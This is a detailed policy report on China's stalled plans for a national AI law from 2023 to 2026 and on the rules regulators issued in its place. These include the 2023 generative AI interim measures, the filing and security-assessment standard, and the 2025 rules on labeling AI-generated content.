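# China's AI law plans and AI regulation under Premier Li Qiang, 2023 to 2026

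## The AI law listed in the plans of 2023 and 2024

Li Qiang became premier of China in March 2023, which made him head of the State Council, the country's cabinet. In June 2023, the State Council put a draft artificial intelligence law on its legislative work plan, the yearly list of bills and regulations for its ministries to work on, and it listed the law again in May 2024. This would be a comprehensive national law, covering AI as a whole rather than a single use or risk. The State Council softened its wording in 2025 and again called for comprehensive legislation in 2026, but as of early November 2026 China had no dedicated national AI law. Regulators and ministries instead governed AI through their own rules, mainly the 2023 interim measures for generative AI and the 2025 labeling rules for AI-made content.

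### How a Chinese law comes about

In China, laws rank directly below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee can pass them. The full NPC meets for about a week each March, so the Standing Committee, a permanent body that meets roughly every two months, passes most laws. Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues on its own authority, rank below laws. Departmental rules, which individual ministries and regulators issue, rank lower still, and a law or State Council regulation overrides them where they conflict. The Legislation Law sets this order, and the NPC amended it in the month Li took office. *Gesetzgebungsgesetz der Volksrepublik China* (2023) has the Chinese text beside a German translation.

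What a Chinese legal text can do depends on its rank. A ministry cannot use departmental rules to take away citizens' rights or add to their duties unless a law or a State Council regulation already provides a basis. It can set warnings and limited fines, but it cannot create a new permit requirement. Ten subjects can be governed only by national law, including crimes and punishments and the basic systems of civil law. *March 2024*, a newsletter from NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, gives the full list (Changhao, 2024). A regulator can therefore impose duties on chatbot companies as long as it can cite an existing statute such as the Cybersecurity Law. A permit system for powerful models would need at least a State Council regulation. A new crime would need a law passed by the legislature, and a new basis for suing an AI developer most likely would too.

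A government bill starts in a ministry. According to the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular that carried the 2025 plan, the drafters do research, consult widely and negotiate with every other department whose duties the bill affects. If it affects staffing, permits, spending or tax breaks, they need the consent of the departments in charge. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft, can send it back, and has to help settle the larger disagreements so that they do not drag on. This stage could be slow for an AI law because the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the police and the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) all have a stake in it.

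After a State Council meeting approves the bill, the premier signs it and it goes to the NPC Standing Committee, which usually deliberates on a bill at three sessions before voting. Bills can stall there. Until 2023, a bill lapsed if the legislature took no action on it for two years after a reading. The amended Legislation Law lets the legislature's leaders keep such a bill pending, as Changhao explains.

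The State Council shares responsibility for the yearly plan with the Communist Party's central leadership. The 2025 circular opens by stating that both had agreed to the plan, and it requires ministries to report major legislative decisions to the Party leadership as they go. This affects how much of the AI law can be credited to Li Qiang personally. Li directs the State Council's work, chairs the meetings at which it approves bills and signs what it sends to the legislature, so no government AI bill could go forward without the premier's signature. But nothing in the plans points to a personal initiative. The published text of the 2025 plan names Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, three times and never mentions Li. Changhao reports that in March 2024 the NPC's spokesperson called off the premier's yearly press conference, the usual occasion for explaining the State Council's priorities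 in public, for that year and the rest of Li's term unless special circumstances arise. The evidence supports calling these the AI law plans of Li's State Council, but not Li's own project.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads on most AI rules, also stands partly outside the cabinet. It is a state agency with the power to issue departmental rules, and the same staff serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. The CAC issues its AI rules as state regulation, but it takes direction from the commission as well as the premier.

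### Seven characters in an annex

The State Council released its 2023 plan on June 6. An annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists the bills in two tiers. The upper tier has 17 numbered bills that the State Council intended to submit to the NPC Standing Committee. Each has its drafters in brackets, such as the NDRC and the grain reserves administration for the food security law, or the Ministry of Education for the preschool education law. The lower tier is a single unnumbered sentence that begins 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, roughly "to prepare to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation". Bills in this tier are called "prepared for submission" below.

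That sentence contains 34 bills. The twenty-fifth, between a radio and television law and a law on pharmacists, is 人工智能法草案, "draft artificial intelligence law". The entry gives only this title, with no drafting ministry, date or description of the content. No bill in this tier has a named drafter, but the omission meant that no agency was publicly responsible for the AI law's text. The CAC, an obvious candidate, is listed elsewhere in the same annex as the drafter of two administrative regulations, on protecting minors online and on network data security. In its official English summary, the State Council (2023) mentioned the 17 numbered bills but not AI.

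Much of the press nonetheless treated the entry as a promise. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the NPC Standing Committee that year. *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (Feng, 2023) counted the law among more than 50 measures up for review. That figure fits the sum of the 17 numbered bills and the 34 listed below them, and so hides the difference between the two groups. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year’s legislative work plan* (2023) also said the draft was on its way to the legislature, but cautioned that there was no specific timeline. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) had the most careful wording, saying that the plan included only "preparing" a draft for review.

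A listing in the plan meant that the government thought a law worth preparing. It did not oblige the State Council to produce a bill within the year, and the State Council could drop the entry later without breaking any rule. Of the 34 bills in the lower tier in June 2023, twelve were still listed as being prepared for submission in the plan of May 2025, including the telecommunications law, the consumption tax law and the radio and television law. Others moved quickly. The State Council had sent amendments to the accounting and statistics laws to the legislature by early 2024, although both were in the lower tier in 2023. Numbered bills could also be delayed. The social assistance law had a number and two named ministries in 2023, but in 2025 it was again among the bills that the State Council still intended to submit.

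The 2024 plan came out on May 9 (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). It listed 21 bills for submission and 30 administrative regulations to write or revise, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). The AI law was again outside the upper tier. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a preparatory project for the second year running.

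The law firm Akin Gump repeated the earlier misreading in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), which told clients that the State Council would submit the draft during 2024. The entry is dated more than three weeks before the plan came out. It correctly said that the public had no draft to read, as the government published no official text of the AI law in 2023 or 2024. It is unknown whether a full draft circulated inside the ministries.

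### What the legislature planned

The NPC Standing Committee keeps its own lists, which went less far on AI than the State Council's. Its plan for 2023 came out on May 29, eight days before the State Council's. NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) names ten new laws among the "backup projects", bills that the legislature expects to pass some day but is unlikely to take up that year. Seven of the ten are also in the lower tier of the State Council's plan, but the AI law is only in the State Council's. One possible reason is timing, since the legislature gave its list preliminary approval in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. But it did not finalize the list until mid-April 2023, when generative AI was already a major topic in China, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

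In September 2023 the legislature released a plan for its full term, which runs to 2028 (translated in NPC Observer, 2023). The plan has 130 titled projects: 79 in Category I, for bills that are fairly ripe and due for submission during the term, and 51 in Category II, for bills that need more work first. Category III lists subjects that need further study before it is clear what law they call for. None of the 130 projects is an AI law, but a paragraph at the end of Category I mentions AI. Under that paragraph, the legislature will schedule deliberation at a suitable time if the Party leadership's decisions call for legislation in certain broad fields. These include national security, national defense, and work to "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

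This was a promotion of sorts, because AI had been a Category III subject in the previous five-year plan. In a separate analysis, NPC Observer reads the paragraph as giving AI legislation the same priority as any other Category I project, but not as guaranteeing that the legislature will consider an AI law. Such plans are flexible, and Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPC Standing Committee, called this one "aspirational and guiding in nature". The two previous legislatures reviewed bills for about 75 percent of their Category I projects and 25 percent of their Category II projects, though they did not necessarily pass them. The 75 percent figure describes projects with a title and an organ responsible for them. AI had neither, so the figure does not imply a three-in-four chance for an AI law.

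The 2024 plan put AI lower still. It listed 39 bills for review, 16 already pending and 23 new. NPC Observer (2024) also counts 23 titled backup projects, again unlikely to reach the floor that year, and AI is not among them. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), the Chinese text of the plan, mentions AI in a clause after the last titled bill. AI is one of several areas there, along with taxation and internet governance, in which unspecified "relevant parties" should press ahead with research and drafting. The legislature would schedule deliberation 视情, "depending on circumstances".

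The legislature released this plan on May 8, 2024, one day before the State Council released its own. The State Council listed a "draft artificial intelligence law", while the legislature, which would have to pass it, listed research into legislation for AI's "healthy development". The legislature's wording is much looser, because one statute, several small ones or a few amendments to existing laws would each satisfy it. The State Council adopted the same wording in 2025.

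Wang Hongyu explained the thinking two months later, at a conference on internet law in Beijing on July 11, 2024. Wang heads the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPC Standing Committee's professional drafting staff. According to Geopolitechs, Wang warned against exaggerating the risks of AI at an early stage and argued that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which held back the country's early motor industry, as a lesson in regulating too soon.

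Wang wanted lawmakers to legislate in stages. Courts and lawmakers should first interpret existing law more broadly, for instance on whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council could receive authority to make rules for particular uses, as had already happened with self-driving vehicles. Lawmakers could address pressing problems with short, narrow statutes or amendments. A general AI law would cover only basic questions common to the whole field, and would have to fit the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. As of November 2026, more than two years after the speech, China had not enacted one.

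### Two drafts from scholars

Legal scholars wrote their own drafts of an AI law because there was no official text to debate. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes these as competing proposals by two groups of policy-oriented academics responding to the State Council's listing of June 2023. Neither draft had any official standing. They are useful evidence of what well-placed experts thought a Chinese AI law could contain, but much less useful for predicting what the government would include.

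The first draft came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, in August 2023. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) presents it in English as a model law, version 1.0, and notes that it is an unofficial scholars' draft. It covered the development, provision and use of AI, and centered on a negative list, a government list of higher-risk kinds of AI. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer AI on the list would first need a permit, while all other AI would only need to be registered. A new National AI Office would be the lead regulator, replacing the existing division of labor among the CAC and several ministries. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, would have additional duties, including regular reports on their social responsibility.

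Version 2.0 followed on April 16, 2024. It kept the split between permits and registration, which Akin Gump describes as a way to spare the industry excessive compliance burdens. Under this version, people who provide free, open-source AI could also have their liability reduced or waived if they had a compliance system that met national standards.

A second team published its draft on March 16, 2024. Seven law schools wrote it with support from other universities, according to Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024). It places heavier safety duties on developers and providers of "critical AI", such as systems in critical infrastructure and very large foundation models, whereas the Academy's draft sorts AI by whether it is on a permit list. It also devotes more space to private disputes. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for harm,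 allows the use of copyrighted material to train models under certain conditions, and deals with copyright in works people make with AI tools.

Both drafts contain provisions that a regulator such as the CAC cannot make through departmental rules, including the Academy's permits and the law schools' provisions on liability and copyright. That is a real argument for a statute. In a speech four months after the second draft, Wang took a different approach to nearly all of these provisions. Wang treated copyright in training data as a matter of interpreting existing law. In Wang's view, risk classes, qualification requirements and the division of liability differed from one use of AI to the next, which was a reason to leave them to narrower laws rather than a general one.

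## The interim measures for generative AI

The CAC finished its own rules for chatbots and image generators while the AI law was still only a title in an annex. It had published a draft for comment on April 11, 2023, two months before the State Council first listed the law. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out on July 13 and took effect on August 15. The CAC issued it jointly with the NDRC, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the state broadcasting regulator. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a comparison of the draft and final texts for the law firm Zhong Lun, Cai (2023) calls the measures China's first rules specifically for generative AI services. They rank as departmental rules.

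### Who is covered, and what providers must do

The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers include companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface (API), according to the English text of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. This exempts a bank whose staff use a language model to summarize internal files, and a laboratory that is still training a model, however powerful. The measures also cover foreign services. If one breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, such as blocking.

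Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that existing law prohibits, including incitement to subversion or separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". They must also guard against discrimination, both when choosing training data and when running the service. Article 9 makes them responsible as producers of online content, a heavier burden than platforms bear for hosting other people's posts. Pan Jingui, a law professor whom Zhong (2026) interviewed for *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, defends this kind of liability, arguing that developers shape what a model generates through their choice of data, design and filtering, so they cannot simply claim the safe-harbor defense of passive platforms.

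Providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources. Training must not infringe intellectual property, and using personal information in the data requires consent or another legal ground. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information from users, or unlawfully keep or share prompts and records that identify them. They must deal promptly with requests to see, correct or delete personal information.

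A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must warn them, limit what they can do or cut them off, then keep the records and report the illegal use. The provider also needs an easy complaints channel with published procedures and response times. For labels on images and video, the measures refer to older rules on synthetic media, which regulators expanded in 2025.

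### From the April draft to the July text

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the April draft in Chinese and English. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only, with an express exemption for research and internal use |
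| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective steps to increase these qualities |
| Assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
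| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Users' data | No profiling based on prompts and usage | No ban on profiling; no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
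| Penalties where other laws set none | Warning, correction order, suspension or termination of service, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, public criticism, correction order, suspension of service; no fine |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers, because language models produce fluent false statements and no company could have guaranteed that its chatbot never would. The three-month deadline had a similar flaw, because retraining makes a bad answer rarer but doesn't rule it out. The draft's Chinese wording on scope was ambiguous and could cover either research in general, as DigiChina's translators read it, or only research that leads to a public service. The final text resolved this ambiguity in the industry's favor.

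Deleting the fine changed less than it appears to, because the fine applied only where no law or State Council regulation already set a penalty. Under both versions, a company that breaks the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law faces the fines in those laws. A few changes made the rules stricter by adding a duty to report illegal output, an article on foreign services, and a ban on content "harming the nation's image".

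The comment period closed on May 10. It is hard to trace any one change to a particular company. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, inferred the likely content of the comments from public statements by industry participants and legal experts. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, write in *平衡与发展* that the drafters absorbed a wide range of public feedback and became more tolerant of an immature technology. They highlight two exemptions, saying that one greatly cut compliance costs during development and the other reassured the many firms that wanted to use AI internally. PwC, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), interprets the removal of the fine as a preference for correction before punishment.

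The official question-and-answer on the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, gives as the first reason for issuing them Xi Jinping's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The list of signatories was probably another factor. The CAC published the draft alone, but the final text also needed the agreement of the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, which are responsible for growth and technology as well as control.

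### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Under the interim measures, a generative AI service needs a security assessment and a filing only if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A start-up that has trained its own language model must therefore decide whether its chatbot meets this test before opening it to the public. The measures do not define the phrase, which comes from older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) finds the same test in the rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. It is hard to argue that a chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone falls outside the test.

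The start-up then applies through its local cyberspace office. Because it has its own model, it needs a national filing with the CAC. If it had built its chatbot on a model that another company had already filed, it would only have to register with the local office, as the CAC explains in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out the tests for the security assessment. It replaced a February 2024 technical document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The numbers below come from the translation of the new standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

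The company first checks its training data. It samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. It then filters the remaining data, and reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least another 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

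Next, to test the model, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these concern violations of socialist core values and nine concern discrimination, and each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and bad medical information, need at least 20 each. Human reviewers grade the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software grades at least 1,000 as well. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This rate applies to the model's raw output, so the filters in the finished product have to catch the remaining bad answers.

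A third test checks which questions the chatbot refuses to answer. The company prepares 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. If they draw 300 from each, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

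Once the filing is complete, the start-up must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, as well as new test questions every month and a new internal assessment after each important change to the model. Users must also be able to stop the company from training on their prompts, and if the app offers this as a menu option, it should take no more than four clicks to reach.

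The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. The 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in its main text, while the other pass rates are in an annex marked "for reference". Companies still have good reason to meet them all, because the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, registration and testing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organizations that drafted it, so some of the largest companies under the rules helped set the standard for their own services.

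### Filings and enforcement so far

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on filed models, according to the CAC. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Foreign companies also file. Apple Intelligence completed a filing for tablets and laptops, according to a November 9 headline listed beside Yicai's report on the new totals, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The CAC's notice does not give the number of refusals or of companies still waiting, which would be better evidence of how strict the regulator is.

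Penalties under the measures themselves are harder to find. Zhong describes two cases from 2025 but does not mention a penalty under the interim measures in either. In one, police penalized a company that supplied training data because it had processed face data without the required assessment of the effects on personal information. In the other, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would generate degrading pictures of soldiers, with tattoos, cigarettes and revealing clothes. By July 2026, the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The totals do not show how many of the products had broken the interim measures rather than other rules.

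Few cases are named under the measures, partly because under Article 21, regulators first look to other laws for penalties. A violation of the measures can therefore end as a case under the Personal Information Protection Law, so the small number of named cases is weak evidence that regulators leave companies alone.

### A licence in practice?

Critics often argue that filing works as a licence. In Chinese administrative law, a filing in principle informs the authorities, while a licence requires their consent. But a chatbot company has to pass an assessment, complete the filing and display its filing number. If the CAC can withhold that number, the company needs the CAC's consent. This would be legally awkward, because a ministry cannot create a permit through departmental rules, and Article 23 of the measures leaves permits to laws and State Council regulations. Some proposals for an AI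 law would give filing a firmer legal basis by writing it into statute.

Compliance also costs small firms more relative to their size. A firm of 20 people needs as many keywords (10,000) and test questions (2,000) as Alibaba, and must update them as often. Only the number of staff who monitor the service varies with the service's size. Registration is cheaper for small firms, but it ties them to a model that someone else has filed. By October 2026, 955 applications had been registered.

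The opposing view is that regulators have been lenient with the industry. The changes between the draft and final text and the pace of filings both support this view. CSET (2025) questions how closely companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models. In its note on the 2025 standard, CSET also questions whether companies will closely follow the stricter requirements, because competition among Chinese developers is fierce.

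Both views are partly true, because the rules are stricter about political content than about intellectual property. The standard requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each political risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for intellectual property. It also requires at least 50 test questions for each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 for copyright infringement. For intellectual property, assessors mostly check for a written policy, a manager in charge and a complaints channel, and they try some test questions with no separate pass rate.

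The measures forbid training that infringes intellectual property, but the Copyright Law determines whether copying a book to train a model is infringement, and it has no provision on the subject. Even a stricter regulator could not settle that question through the measures. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Zhong that courts can use them as evidence of a company's duty of care or of industry standards, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns a work or whether someone has infringed it. Zeng expects an amended Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases to settle the question. Some Chinese books already carry a notice on the copyright page that forbids AI training. Under the 2025 standard, companies should not collect material if its owners have expressly forbidden this, but a publisher who sues would still have to win under the Copyright Law.

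## Softer wording and content labeling rules in 2025

The State Council dropped the draft AI law from the legislative plan it released on May 14, 2025, after listing it by name for two years. The plan's only sentence on the subject is 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, or "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, right after a list of regulations on matters such as copyright and historic towns.

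The annex names 16 bills due to go to the legislature and 25 prepared for submission. None is about AI, and neither is any of the administrative regulations. "Legislative work" is also vaguer than "draft law", because it could mean a State Council regulation or a few amendments. The plan treats outbound investment the same way, with a sentence about advancing legislation but no title in the annex. Work on an AI bill may still have continued. The published plan is marked as abridged, and it allows ministries to keep studying projects it doesn't list.

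The change was easy to miss in English. Xinhua's official summary, *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025), left AI out. The consultancy Trivium China told subscribers in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That understates the change, since what had been listed as a titled bill was now only a subject for legislation.

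The legislature's position barely changed in 2025. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for the year, which its leaders revised on April 18, lists 14 bills already under review, 23 new ones and 22 titled projects in preparation. AI appears after all of these, in a clause that also covers taxation and online violations, and the wording is almost the same as in 2024. The State Council had already adopted the legislature's wording and kept it until 2026, when it called for comprehensive legislation.

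### Why the wording changed

The State Council did not explain the change in its circular. The closest official statement from that spring is the NPC Standing Committee's work report of March 8, in which the committee promised more research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, according to *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* (Cao, 2025). That statement does not explain why the committee wanted more research before a bill.

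MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) described the work report as cautious about a comprehensive law "amid industry calls for growth and technology rivalry with the US". The link to growth and rivalry is MLex's inference. The part about growth has some official support, because Wang Hongyu of the legislature's drafting staff had argued in 2024 that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Rivalry with the United States may have made the State Council more receptive to that argument in 2025, but events that year probably don't explain the phrase itself, which the legislature had been using since September 2023.

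Another explanation is that the technology changes too fast for one statute. Liu Yanhong, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Zhong that a unified law does not suit the rapid development of AI in China, though Liu also rejects leaving the field to scattered rules. Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University describes the country's approach as small, quick steps, with regulators solving problems one setting at a time. Both were discussing in 2026 how China should legislate, not why the State Council had edited its plan. The 2025 circular includes a similar general instruction that the authorities should first authorize trials and gather experience where conditions for a law are not ripe, but it doesn't apply this to AI by name.

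Disagreement among agencies is also plausible because many have a stake in AI, but there is less evidence for it. The circular's instruction to settle major disputes applies to every bill in the plan, and nothing in it suggests a dispute over AI. The wish to protect growth and avoid legislating too early is the best supported of the proposed explanations, because an official involved in lawmaking had defended it in public.

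### What the labeling rules require

Regulators kept writing rules in the meantime. In March 2025 the CAC, the ministries of industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator issued measures on labeling AI-made content, effective September 1. The English text is in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details and took effect the same day (the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025)).

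In the CAC's question-and-answer on the measures, an official calls them a "normative document" that adds detail to the labeling duties in earlier rules. Such documents rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties, so Article 13 leaves punishment to existing laws and rules. Barbara Li, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the possible consequences include fines, suspension of business, loss of permits and, in severe cases, criminal liability.

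Providers must add an explicit label, one that people can see or hear, when their service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, AI writing tools, cloned voices, face swaps and video generators. A written label has to mention both AI and the fact that it generated or synthesized the content. "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough. The form depends on the content:

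| Content | Explicit label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" corner mark | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner; height at least 5 percent of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice at normal speed, or a short-long, short-short rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; at least 5 percent of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
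| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture; at least 5 percent of the shortest side |
| Chat window or similar interface | Words | Always visible near the content or elsewhere on the screen |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's network technology bureau, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the drafters wanted a label for short clips that was less intrusive than a spoken notice.

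The implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, in a field with "AIGC" in its name. It records whether the content is AI-made, who provided the generating service, which platform distributes the file, and the number that the provider and the platform each assign to it. Two more fields, which are optional for providers, hold security information such as a digital signature that would expose tampering.

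Watermarks embedded in the picture or sound are optional as well. The CAC official said that watermarking multimedia files and hiding labels in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The standard does not require embedded marks to survive compression and conversion, although Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that it does.

App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labeling materials. Users who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

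Article 9 makes one large exception, allowing a provider to give a user output without an explicit label if the user asks for it. The exception does not cover the metadata label. The provider must first set out the user's labeling duties in the service agreement, and then keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. An advertising studio, for example, can get a clip without an explicit label to edit. According to the CAC official, the studio must still declare the AI content and add an explicit label before releasing the result to the public.

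### One video from the tool to a repost

Suppose a user generates a vertical video, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, of a flood that never happened. The tool must put a notice at the edge or in a corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds, in characters at least 54 pixels high. In the metadata, it also sets the AI field to 1, which means the content is definitely AI-made, and the tool's provider enters its name and item number. The same name and number go in the platform's fields because no platform has handled the file yet.

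The user uploads the video to a platform and must declare that it is AI-made. The platform must check the metadata whether or not the user does so. It finds the value 1, displays a clear notice beside the video saying it is AI-generated, and replaces the entries in the metadata's platform fields with its own details. If someone downloads the intact file and posts it on a second platform, that platform's details replace the first's. Yu says the system keeps only the last platform's details to reduce the cost of storing and processing the data.

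Now suppose someone records the video from a screen, starting after the two-second notice has gone, and posts the recording on the second platform. The new file has no AI metadata. If the person declares that the video is AI-made, the platform must add a notice that it *may* be, and enter the value 2. If the person declares nothing but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it must add a notice that the video is *suspected* AI content, and enter the value 3. If the platform detects nothing either, the video appears without a label.

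The person who reposted the video broke the rules by failing to declare it, and also by removing the label if they did so maliciously. But the rules now depend on that person's honesty or on the platform's detection software, and Yu wrote in February 2026 that detection was not mandatory. The link to the original tool is also gone. Zheng Fei, a professor of evidence law, told Zhong that the chain of labels can show who generated, altered and distributed an item. That overstates what the labels can show even for an intact file, because the metadata has no field for who edited it and records only the latest platform.

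*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labeling under EU law, also warns that marks added when content is generated are easy to remove. It concludes that platforms therefore carry much of the responsibility.

### How much content carries a label

Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* (2025) reported that WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu had begun to show labels by the first week of September 2025. Four months after the rules took effect, according to Yu, generative AI services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labeled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion labeled files. Platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items.

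The regulator's preliminary figures measure the scale of labeling but not the compliance rate, which also depends on how many AI-made items people posted without a label. The two totals can't be compared either, because many of the 150 billion items were never meant for a social media platform.

Yu also cites a survey of internet users that the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee conducted one month after the rules took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4 percent had noticed a clear increase in labels, and 60 percent thought labels helped them recognize AI content. Yu gives no sample size or method, and the committee also issued guidance for the labeling system. The survey is some evidence that people see the labels, but it cannot measure how much AI content they failed to recognize.

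In October 2026, more than a year after the rules took effect, Zhong reported that much AI content in short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still had no label. Zhong gave no count, but the report appeared in a newspaper of the state prosecution service, which has little reason to exaggerate the failure of a government policy. Zhong also cites media reports of a sample survey by an unnamed university team in western China, which supposedly found that users' skepticism toward content of unknown origin rose by nearly 40 percent after labeling began. The team also reported that tracing the source took 12 hours in one cross-border fake news case, against an earlier average of 72. The first figure is weak evidence without the team's name, the sample or the questions, and the second compares one case with an average. An audit that posted known AI content and counted the labels would be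 better evidence.

Regulators appear to have decided that voluntary declaration was not enough. From June 14, 2026, short-video platforms made the AI declaration a required choice at upload and stopped distributing videos without a proper label, according to a commentary by Zhang Xiaowen (2026) on the state-run site China.com.cn. The notice must appear within the first three seconds. Platforms must also build detection models and closely review suspected AI content, which goes beyond what Yu had described in February. People who conceal AI content risk having their videos removed, their reach cut or their accounts closed. A separate rule has required a notice in every episode of AI-made micro-dramas since September 2026, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

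It is harder to tell how often anyone is punished for a missing label. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a CAC campaign removed over 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, vulgar or violent content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the totals do not list labeling violations separately. An earlier campaign, which according to Xiong had removed more than 960,000 items by June 2025, came before the labeling rules took effect.

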